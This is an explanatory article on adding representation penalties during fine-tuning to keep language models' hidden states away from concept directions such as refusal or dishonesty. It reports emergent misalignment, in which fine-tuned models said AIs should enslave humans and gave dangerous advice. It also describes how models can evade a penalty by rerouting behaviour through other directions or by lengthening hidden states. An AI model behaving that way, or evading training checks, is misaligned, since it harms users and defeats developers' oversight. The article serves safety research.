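# Fine-tuning penalties that move a model's hidden states away from a concept direction

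## What a representation penalty is

A representation penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training loss that depends on the network's internal activations, whereas ordinary losses depend only on its output. Language model researchers add such penalties during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. They usually do this to keep the model's activations away from a direction that represents, or seems to represent, something unwanted, such as dishonesty or a tendency to give harmful advice. Reducing gender bias was an early use. Researchers still disagree about whether the method changes what a model does or only the quantity the penalty measures.

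### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (its embedding), passes the vector through a stack of layers, then converts it into a probability for every token that might come next. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

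The layers do not replace the vector; each one adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token's vector separately. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, a layer does this to a hidden state x:

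x′ = x + Attention(x and the states of earlier tokens)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final state into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The residual stream is a sum, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes. If you rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of a hidden state to be meaningful, and it is more natural to look for meaning in directions, which can combine all the coordinates.

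### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a developer runs example texts through the model and adjusts the weights so that the correct next tokens become more probable. Developers usually measure success by the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p) over the correct tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each one. A token's loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

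Cross-entropy depends only on these final probabilities, so two models with quite different hidden states can have the same loss. A representation penalty favours some of these hidden states over others.

Several experiments in later sections use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx, and training changes only A and B. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A is 16 by 2,048 and B is 2,048 by 16, so together they hold 65,536. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3.

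In standard LoRA, B usually starts at zero, so the addition has no effect at first (*BaLoRA*, 2026). After training, the developer can merge BA into W, and the model then runs at its original speed. LoRA is also convenient for penalties because switching the adapter off restores the original model for comparison.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might be a direction comes from word embeddings, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Interpretability researchers now call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. In this version, the hidden state halfway through a lie about the capital of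 Australia would include vectors for Australia, English, the sentence's grammar, and perhaps dishonesty.

There is good evidence that some concepts are represented by a single direction. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers shifted to the bridge. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also collects counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week, which no single direction can capture.

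How well a linear direction captures a concept also depends on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" discs from "your" discs with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. A "dishonesty direction" is therefore a researcher's estimate, made at one layer of one model from one set of examples. The direction may also capture other features, because models pack many features into overlapping parts of the space. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from contrasting examples can pick up whatever else differed between them.

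Suppose, though, that the direction is a good one. Call it d, and give it length 1. Two numbers then express how a hidden state h relates to it:

projection = h · d

cosine similarity = (h · d) / (length of h)

The projection is the length of the part of h that lies along d, with a minus sign if that part points opposite to d. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and d. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the length of h.

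If the concept direction is d = (1, 0) and the hidden state is h = (3, 4), then h has length 5, its projection onto d is 3, and its cosine similarity with d is 3/5 = 0.6. If fine-tuning moves h to (5, 12), which has length 13, the projection rises to 5 but the cosine similarity falls to 5/13, or about 0.38. Whether the hidden state now contains more of the concept depends on which measure is used. The same can happen in 2,048 dimensions, so it matters which of the two a penalty contains.

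### The objective and one training step

The general objective is

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ × representation penalty

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the second term counts. With λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on worked reasoning in mathematics, code and other subjects, and aimed to preserve the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Before training, they computed a direction for each layer that separates refusing from complying, and they kept these directions fixed throughout training.

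At each step, the training program runs a batch of reasoning examples through the model with the LoRA adapter on. It keeps the hidden states at the chosen layers and uses the output probabilities to compute the cross-entropy loss. It then runs the same batch with the adapter off to get the original model's hidden states. A penalty that doesn't compare the model with its original version doesn't need this second pass. To compute the penalty, the program subtracts the original hidden state from the current one at each chosen layer, projects the difference onto the concept direction, squares the result and averages over the layers. It multiplies this average by λ, which was 0.5 in these runs, and adds it to the cross-entropy loss. Backpropagation then computes how the total would respond to a small change in each trainable weight, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the total.

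At the first step, B is still zero, so the two passes match exactly, the penalty is zero, and only cross-entropy drives the update. The penalty takes effect once training has started to move the hidden states. A penalty at layer 20 can directly affect only the weights in layers up to 20, because only those help to produce the hidden state there. The later layers train on cross-entropy alone, as *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) notes about its own method.

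### Three different aims

People describe quite different penalties in much the same words. Let p be the projection of a hidden state on the concept direction during fine-tuning, and p₀ the projection in the original model on the same input. A developer might want to push hidden states away from the direction, whatever p₀ was. Or the aim might be to hold their position along it fixed, so that p stays near p₀. A third possibility is to block increases only, leaving p free to fall. With p₀ = 3 and a simple squared penalty for each aim, the values come out like this:

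| p during fine-tuning | Push away: p² | Hold fixed: (p − 3)² | Block increases: max(0, p − 3)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 4 |

A model whose hidden states have not moved has a penalty of 9 in the first column and 0 in the other two. A model whose projection has dropped to 1 does well in the first column, badly in the second, and acceptably in the third.

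A penalty that pushes hidden states away from a concept direction suits a developer who is unhappy with the starting model. Its drawback is that it applies even where the original model used the concept harmlessly. For example, a model presumably needs some representation of dishonesty to follow a story about a con artist. *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) used the opposite approach, a loss that pulls activations towards a chosen vector.

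The other two aims use a base-anchored penalty, which measures change from a frozen copy of the starting model. They suit a developer who is satisfied with the starting model and worries that fine-tuning will make it worse. They will not correct faults the starting model already has.

Zhu and colleagues hold the position fixed. They chose a squared penalty because, in the 3B model, fine-tuning without the penalty had moved some layers one way along the direction and some the other. The drawback is that it penalizes a shift towards refusal as much as an equal shift away from it.

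Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise movement one way only. Instead of a single direction, they use 20 features, called SAE latents, from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents hidden states using a small number of active features. Their penalty is zero until fine-tuning pushes one of these latents past its original value in the direction associated with misbehaviour. This usually means penalising increases, but for latents that fall as a model starts to misbehave, it means penalising decreases.

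### How a penalty differs from steering

Steering also uses concept directions, and it is easy to mix up with a penalty. To steer a model, one adds a multiple of the direction to its hidden states while it runs:

h ← h + αd

Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states and leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the vector restores the original model. A representation penalty changes the weights during fine-tuning so that the model produces different hidden states, without anyone editing those states directly during or after training. The developer no longer needs the concept direction once training ends.

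With steering, the developer chooses α and so knows the exact size of the edit. A penalty only raises the loss for certain hidden states, and the optimiser may make any weight change that lowers the total loss. Some of these changes will be what the developer intended, but others may produce the same behaviour through activations that the penalty does not cover, which is called rerouting.

### Emergent misalignment

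Several of the experiments in later sections try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model harmful much more broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice in reply to innocent questions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

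The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on security. A model can apparently learn to write insecure code without misbehaving more broadly, and the developer can measure the two separately, so emergent misalignment is a natural test for penalties.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on 300 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on ordinary reasoning examples, with another model as judge. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3%.

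### Measured geometry and behaviour

A falling penalty shows that hidden states have changed in the way the penalty measures, at the layers it covers, on the training text. But the developer usually cares about how the model answers other people's questions, and can only find that out by asking it questions and judging the answers.

Zhu and colleagues computed their penalty only on reasoning examples, never on harmful requests. They argue that restraining the effect of the adapter's weights in training restrains it everywhere, because the weights are the same for every input. This doesn't seem to follow, since the weights' effect on a hidden state depends on the input they multiply. A change that is close to zero along the concept direction for algebra problems could still be large for a question about explosives.

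Their own results also show that reducing movement along the direction does not always restore a model's original behavior. When they applied the penalty to their first choice of layers, movement along the direction on harmful requests shrank to almost nothing at those layers in both the 3B and 7B models. The share of harmful requests fulfilled fell from 25.3% to 11.3% in the 7B model, slightly below the original model's 13.3%. In the 3B model, it fell only from 20.3% to 18.7%, compared with 10.0% for the original model. They had to check the answers to the 300 requests to find that only the 7B model had recovered.

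## Choosing a direction that controls the behaviour

The developer has to check both that hidden states move along the chosen direction when the concept is present and that moving them along it changes the model's behaviour. For example, a direction might track dishonesty perfectly even though no later layer uses it to determine what the model writes. The optimiser could then easily satisfy a penalty on that direction by removing the signal, and the model would lie as much as before.

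### Difference in means

The most common way to get a direction is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the concept, average the hidden states over each set, and subtract one average from the other. For refusal, the two sets are harmful and harmless requests:

r = (mean hidden state on harmful requests) − (mean hidden state on harmless requests)

d = r / (length of r)

If the hidden states average (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones, then r is (4, 3), which has length 5, and d is (0.8, 0.6). *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses this formula with 450 requests of each kind, taking the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

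The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who used only 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They computed a vector for every layer and for each of the formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens therefore has 160 candidate refusal directions. To choose one, they tested every candidate on 32 further requests of each kind. They projected it out and measured how strongly the model still tended to refuse the harmful requests, then added it and measured whether the model now tended to refuse the harmless ones. They measured this tendency by the log-odds that the answer's first token was one that usually opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", because generating full answers for every candidate would have been slow.

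They picked the candidate direction whose removal lowered refusal the most, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to push the average log-odds of refusing a harmless request above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The direction also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where it might only suppress the word "I".

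The chosen layer was layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, so copying a layer number, or even a relative depth, from another model is risky. The directions also varied in quality. Llama 3 8B's direction scored 7.7 on the test of inducing refusal, while Llama 3 70B's scored 0.13 and only just passed.

A difference in means also doesn't determine where the zero point along the direction should be. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, point out that harmless requests may not sit near zero along the refusal direction. When they set the projection to zero in early small-scale trials, the model's performance dropped significantly, so they used the average for harmless requests instead. A penalty that pushes projections towards zero could also reduce performance.

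### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made list of directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations z, most of them zero, and its decoder holds one vector for each latent. Together they approximately rebuild the hidden state:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each latent has an activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present at a token, and a decoder vector, which can steer the model when added to hidden states. In BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu choose latents by steering with the decoder vectors, but penalise the activations.

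The developer doesn't need to write contrasting examples to get these directions, but does need to choose among them, and the autoencoder in BLOCK-EM has about 131,000 latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) shows that choosing a latent by the texts on which it is active can fail. One latent was strongly active on the word "primary", but amplifying it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Latents chosen for their effect on the output steered two to three times better.

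### Detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a case where the difference-in-means direction detects a concept perfectly but steers the model the wrong way. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier told the two kinds apart with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The difference-in-means vector also separated them perfectly. But the model still made up answers about roughly 70% of the fake entities, and adding the difference-in-means vector made it refuse less often. They also amplified a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent that was active on 88% of the fake entities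 and none of the real ones, but refusals didn't change even when the latent was at 50 times its normal strength.

They then built a refusal direction from the model's output side. Each token has a row in the unembedding matrix, and adding that row to the final hidden state raises the token's score. They averaged the rows for words that open refusals, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". The cosine similarity between this direction and the difference-in-means vector was −0.06, close to what unrelated directions would give in 2,304 dimensions. They made a second detection direction from the rows for cautious openers like "Unfortunately", minus the rows for confident ones. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Across four models, this cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20.

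Galeone and colleagues considered replacing the steering test with the cosine between a detecting direction and a controlling one, but rejected the idea because of their results on a behaviour that is easy to steer, the model's habit of wrapping JSON in code-block markers. A single output direction, the row for an opening brace minus the row for the marker, separated wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding it removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions did. But a difference-in-means vector for the same habit was nearly perpendicular to that output direction. A low cosine can therefore occur whether or not the behaviour is steerable. The cosine also depends on the choice of detector, since the two detection directions for fake entities were nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11.

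The paper then describes detecting and acting as separate faculties, which seems too strong. Adding the cautious-opener direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so it did have some control. In a small test on 20 fake entities, adding it raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while adding the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%, a difference of one answer. The result about the difference-in-means vector is firmer. That vector, the kind people most often put into a penalty, apparently captured differences in how the questions were built.

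### How BLOCK-EM selects its features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu make the steering test part of the selection. They start with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy that they made misaligned by fine-tuning it for one epoch on incorrect financial advice. They run both models on 44 prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour such as deception, and select the direction in three stages.

**Activation shifts.** For each latent k at layer 20, they average its activation over all tokens and prompts in each model, and take the difference:

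Δₖ = (mean activation in the misaligned model) − (mean activation in the base model)

They keep the 250 latents with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.

Induce-and-repair steering tests whether a latent affects the misbehaviour, since a latent may shift without having anything to do with it. For each latent that rose, the method adds the latent's decoder vector to the base model's hidden states and counts how many more answers become misaligned. It then subtracts the vector from the misaligned model's hidden states and counts how many fewer answers are misaligned. For latents that fell, it swaps the signs. The latent's score is the sum of the two effects. If steering takes the base model from 0% to 10% misaligned and the misaligned model from 40% to 25%, the latent scores 25 points. The steering vectors are large, at 0.7 times the median length of a hidden state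 to induce misalignment and 0.4 times to repair it. The method keeps the 40 highest-scoring latents from each group.

**Ranking under a limit on incoherence.** Using one strength for every latent is unfair because some latents are more potent than others. It can also mislead, because a hard enough push turns answers into nonsense, which the judge model doesn't count as misaligned. So they try each remaining latent at strengths from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, score it at the highest strength that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%, and keep the best 20 latents. For the set in their main experiments, they ranked by repair alone, among latents that could also induce some misalignment, but they report that this made little difference.

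Two control experiments tested whether the steering stages improved the choice of latents. One applied the penalty to 20 random latents, and the other to the 20 that fine-tuning had shifted most. Penalising random latents did not reduce emergent misalignment. Penalising the most shifted ones reduced it somewhat, but much less than penalising latents that had passed the steering tests. The random set is a fairly weak baseline, because few latents are active on any given token and a penalty on 20 arbitrary ones may have been close to zero throughout training. The most shifted latents are a better comparison because fine-tuning certainly moves them.

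In other ablations, the penalty worked less well when the researchers shuffled which latents it stopped from rising and which it stopped from falling, or when they penalised only one of the two groups. As they increased the set from 1 latent to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13, but the three latents added just before that point did little on their own. This suggests that the misbehaviour depends on a group of features and that a penalty has to cover enough of them. Across 15 sets built from different misaligned models and with different ranking rules, no model or rule had a clear advantage once the sets were the same size.

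The layer did matter. The penalty was much weaker when the whole procedure was repeated at layer 32, the last one, although the only autoencoder used there came from a slightly different version of Llama.

The procedure's main drawback is that it requires a misaligned model, so developers can't use it to find the features behind a failure they can't produce in advance.

### Checking that a direction is specific

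Steering can show that a direction affects the behaviour of interest, but it can't rule out that the direction also encodes other differences between the two sets of texts, such as subject and wording.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removes much of the problem by keeping the answer the same. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first writes an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processes that answer twice, once after a description of the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same writer as careful. The answer's tokens are identical, so any difference in their hidden states must come from the description rather than the answer's topic or phrasing. The descriptions still differ in wording and sometimes in length.

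Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, the differences between paired descriptions at 24 layers gave 288 vectors. Nadaf reduced these to the four directions that best summarise them, which form a four-dimensional "persona subspace" instead of a single direction. Nadaf built subspaces for style (such as formal against casual writing) and topic in the same way, again from 12 varied pairs. An earlier version used the same formal-casual pair everywhere, which made the style subspaces look artificially alike.

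To compare two subspaces of dimension k, Nadaf takes the k angles between them and averages their squared cosines:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Persona in one domain and persona in another | 0.513 |
| Style in one domain and style in another | 0.801 |
| Topic in one domain and topic in another | 0.455 |
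| Shared persona subspace and shared style subspace | 0.182 |
| Shared persona subspace and shared topic subspace | 0.097 |
| Random subspaces | below 0.002 |

The persona subspaces for the four domains clearly have much in common. Style is even more consistent across domains, but this isn't evidence that persona is really style, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. The relevant measure is how much of the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. Nadaf merged the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each contrast and found that persona had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, both below the limit of 0.30 set in advance. The overlap between domains is also 2.8 times the overlap with style, above the preset minimum of 2.

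An overlap of 0.182 is still more than 100 times what chance would give, so the persona subspace is partly stylistic. A check like this covers only the alternatives someone thought to test. Nadaf separately found a mean cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, which the comparisons with style and topic could not have revealed. A subspace could pass all these checks without affecting behaviour, so Nadaf also ran steering and projection experiments.

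### Fixed or recomputed directions

A direction is specific to the model it was extracted from, and fine-tuning changes that model. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, extracted the refusal direction at several points during ordinary fine-tuning and found that it turned away from the original, most sharply early on. A penalty with a fixed direction may therefore act on a direction that the model no longer uses for refusal.

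In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried recomputing the refusal direction during training. They were developing DeepRefusal, a method that projects out this direction at random layers and tokens and trains the model to refuse anyway. They found the recomputed directions "very unstable" and hard to keep valid. A valid direction causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed. They went back to a single direction computed before training, which they found sufficient, though they give no figures for the comparison.

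Yu and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar method. They recompute the refusal direction for each training batch from random samples of harmful and harmless requests, and this training made three models more resistant to attacks. So recomputing can work, at least when the aim is to project the direction out. A penalty is harder to interpret when the direction is recomputed, because it can fall when the new estimate points elsewhere, even if the hidden states have hardly changed. With a fixed direction, a change in the penalty reflects a change in the hidden states.

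A middle course is to recompute the direction only between rounds of training. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) start each round with a difference in means, then optimise the direction so that adding or removing it strongly affects refusal. They project out this direction and all earlier ones while training the model to refuse, then look for the next. The trained models had several refusal directions, each able to cause refusal independently of the others. This suggests that a model trained to suppress a behaviour along one direction may reroute it through another.

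Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw signs of this when longer training brought misalignment back despite their penalty. They repeated their selection procedure on the resulting model and found 20 latents at the same layer, with an average steering score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. Penalising the new latents together with the old ones kept misalignment lower than penalising the old ones alone. It therefore seems safer to add newly found directions to a penalty than to replace the old ones, which the model might start using again.

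## Writing the penalty term

The penalty term is a formula that turns each hidden state h into a number for training to lower. Most formulas use one of the two measures introduced earlier, the projection p = h · d or the cosine similarity c = p / ‖h‖, where d is the concept direction, with length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Formulas that look interchangeable can have minima in different places, and training moves hidden states towards the minimum even if the developer intended something else.

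### Signed, squared and clipped cosines

The simplest penalty is c itself. Its minimum is −1, where h points directly away from d, so it keeps pushing h away from d even after the concept is gone. With a dishonesty direction, this extra push may not make the model more honest, because a difference in means only separates honest texts from dishonest ones. A hidden state pushed far past those of honest texts may also be unlike anything the later layers processed in training. At −1, h would be a multiple of −d and could carry no other information. Cross-entropy stops the model from reaching −1, but each step toward it still lowers the penalty.

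A signed penalty also lets tokens offset each other. Training programs usually average over tokens, so cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, the same as two tokens with no trace of the concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) rules this out in its general framework by defining the loss as the task loss plus λ times a "violation" that can never be negative. The paper adds that a developer can penalise the average violation in a text or the largest one, and that this choice affects how easily a model can evade the penalty.

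Squaring the cosine moves the penalty's minimum to a cosine of 0, where h is perpendicular to d. The penalty c² pushes the cosine towards 0 from either side, so it doesn't matter which end of d is the dishonest one. But it also penalizes a cosine of −0.3 as much as 0.3. If the −0.3 came from a plainly honest sentence, training will push that sentence's hidden state towards dishonesty.

A developer who only wants less of a concept can use max(0, c), the ReLU function, which equals the cosine c when c is positive and zero otherwise. The penalty stops pushing a hidden state away from the concept direction once the two are perpendicular.

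### The gradient of the cosine

The minimum determines where a penalty leads, and the gradient determines how hard it pushes on the way. The gradient of p with respect to h is d, and the gradient of ‖h‖ is h/‖h‖. Applying the quotient rule to c = p/‖h‖ gives

gradient of c = (d − c · h/‖h‖) / ‖h‖

The subtracted term is the part of d that lies along h. This leaves only the part of d perpendicular to h in the brackets, and its length is sin θ, where θ is the angle between d and h. So the gradient has size sin θ / ‖h‖.

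If h = (3, 4, 0) and d = (1, 0, 0), then ‖h‖ is 5, the cosine is 0.6 and sin θ is 0.8. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096, 0), which has size 0.16. Subtracting it from h once gives (2.872, 4.096, 0), with a cosine of about 0.574. The step lowers the first coordinate, which holds the concept, but also raises the second, which is unrelated to it.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, use the same formula for image models trained to align the vectors of two versions of one picture. They point out that a step at right angles to a vector can only make it longer. Here the length goes from 5 to 5.003. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) notes that the gradient of a plain dot product, by contrast, can change a vector's length as freely as its direction.

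Dividing by ‖h‖ weakens the push on long hidden states. One small step lowers the cosine by roughly the step size times sin²θ/‖h‖², so at the same angle, a hidden state six times as long turns 36 times more slowly. Draganov and colleagues prove a bound of this form for pairs of vectors, and in their simulations, great length slowed training much more than a wide angle did. Residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, so the same cosine penalty probably pushes less at late layers than at early ones.

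The push also vanishes when h and d are perfectly aligned, because sin θ is then zero. *DSFNet* (2024), a paper on ranking travel routes, describes this problem in a loss that uses cosines to push vectors apart, and notes that a loss on the angle itself avoids it. With a fixed concept direction the problem rarely arises, because cosines close to 1 are unusual in thousands of dimensions.

By the chain rule, squaring the cosine c multiplies its gradient by 2c. The gradient is then 1.2 times that of the signed cosine at c = 0.6 but only a tenth of it at c = 0.05, so the squared penalty does little to remove a small remaining component along the concept direction. The clipped cosine has the same gradient as the signed cosine while c is positive and zero gradient once c is negative.

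### Lowering the cosine by growing the vector

Training can lower the cosine between a hidden state and the concept direction by making the hidden state longer, without reducing its projection onto that direction. In the earlier example, h = (3, 4, 0) and the concept direction lies along the first coordinate. If training leaves the first coordinate at 3 and raises the second to about 29.85, the length of h grows from 5 to 30 and the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The squared cosine falls from 0.36 to 0.01, but the projection is still 3.

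If h could move freely, very small gradient steps would take it to about (0.5, 4.97, 0) instead, which also has a cosine of 0.1 and therefore the same penalty. But the optimiser adjusts weights, which move many hidden states at once, and it is also lowering cross-entropy. If later layers need those three units of the concept to predict the training text, the longer vector may give a lower total loss.

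Making h longer does weaken the concept for the next layer, because attention and the MLP each normalise their input before using it. The simplified layer equations given earlier left out this step, which *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes. Apart from a constant and some learned scaling, the common form of normalisation divides h by its length. The concept component that reaches the next layer is then proportional to the cosine, which falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

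It also weakens every other component of h that did not grow. Suppose h had a third coordinate of 1 that represented the subject of the sentence. Its normalised value would fall from about 0.20 to 0.03. The ratio of concept to subject would still be 3 to 1, so a layer that learned to amplify both would recover their earlier values.

A later layer could also undo the change completely. Normalisation affects only the copy that a layer takes as input, while the residual stream carries the full vector onwards. If a later layer subtracted 25.85 from the second coordinate, the stream would be back at (3, 4, 0), and a penalty at an earlier layer would not discourage this rerouting.

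There is some evidence that cosine penalties make hidden states longer in language models. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models with a clipped cosine penalty, of a kind described below, and plotted the lengths of hidden states on a few harmful texts. Their loss on harmful texts did not control these lengths, which they found "often dramatically increase". But in one of the image models that Draganov and colleagues trained, the vectors got shorter even without weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They attribute this to the weights, which all the vectors share and which can't move each one independently.

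A developer can check for growth with little extra compute by recording the average length and projection of the hidden states alongside the penalty. If the cosine falls while the projection stays steady and the length rises, the cosine is falling only because the hidden states are getting longer. Weight decay can help keep lengths down, and in LoRA fine-tuning it also pulls the model back towards its original weights.

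### Penalising the projection

The squared projection, p², is not divided by the length of h. Its gradient is 2p · d, which for h = (3, 4, 0) is (6, 0, 0), so it pushes only on the concept component. Raising the second coordinate from 4 to 29.85 leaves the penalty at 9. If every coordinate of h doubles, the gradient of p² also doubles, while that of the cosine halves. The square is necessary because p alone has no minimum, so training could lower it forever.

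The corresponding loophole for a squared-projection penalty is to shrink the whole vector. At (0.3, 0.4, 0) the squared projection is only 0.09, but the cosine is still 0.6, and normalisation gives the next layer the same input as before. Shrinking seems harder for a model than growth, because the residual stream is a sum and some layer would have to write the negative of most of what was already there. Anything later layers add would also count for ten times as much relative to the shrunken stream.

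Neither measure is safe alone. A sensible arrangement is to penalise one and watch the other.

### Where zero lies

Both c² and p² treat zero as the absence of the concept. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this has no justification in general. Typical hidden states are often far from the origin, and the usual level of a behaviour in a model is seldom "none". They measure the concept from a reference point instead:

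projection relative to h_ref = (h − h_ref) · d

Suppose the projection p averages 10 for texts without the concept and 14 for texts with it. The penalty p² is then 100 for an average text without the concept and 196 for an average text with it. This penalty is smallest at p = 0, ten units below the average for texts without the concept, where neither kind of text occurs. The penalty (p − 10)² is closer to what a developer would want, because it is 0 for an average text without the concept and 16 for an average text with it.

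How much this matters depends on the model. Marshall and colleagues steered refusal in ten models. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, setting the projection to zero turned the answers into strings of digits and word fragments, while setting it to the average for harmless requests produced fluent text. Projecting out the same kind of direction doesn't cause this collapse in Llama models. When Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations, they found that the edit was too strong in the RWKV model but not in Llama 2. Yu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in the small-scale trials mentioned earlier.

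A penalty disrupts the model less than an edit does, because changes that ruin the predictions raise the cross-entropy loss. But if the zero point is badly placed, the two losses will conflict on texts that needed no correction.

An average hidden state far from zero also distorts cosines. If all of a model's hidden states share a large common part whose cosine with d is 0.2, every text starts with a cosine near 0.2, whatever it is about. The developer can subtract the average hidden state before computing the cosine. But layers normalise h itself, not h minus its average, so the centred cosine no longer matches the share of the concept that the next layer receives.

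A cosine is effectively zero if it is no larger than the typical cosine between h and a random direction. The squared cosines of h with n perpendicular axes in n dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/n, and the typical cosine is about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.022 in 2,048 and 0.016 in 4,096. The cosine of 0.6 in the worked example is therefore about the chance level in three dimensions, but it would be 27 times the chance level in Qwen2.5-3B, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions.

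Reducing a cosine from 0.02 to 0.001 has little benefit, and a penalty with a threshold, such as max(0, c − 0.05), would avoid doing so. The formula for the chance level assumes that hidden states spread evenly in all directions, which they don't, so the developer should measure that level on the actual model using a sample of random directions.

### Penalties relative to the original model

A base-anchored penalty avoids most of these difficulties because it compares each hidden state's projection p with p₀, its projection in the original model. The penalty (p − p₀)² has the gradient 2(p − p₀) · d. The one-sided version, max(0, p − p₀)², has the same gradient when p is above p₀ and zero gradient otherwise.

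Squaring the drift keeps both penalties small for small changes. A drift of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.01, while a drift of 2 gives a penalty of 4. That is reasonable if small drifts are harmless, but small drifts at each of 30 layers could add up to a substantial one with almost no penalty.

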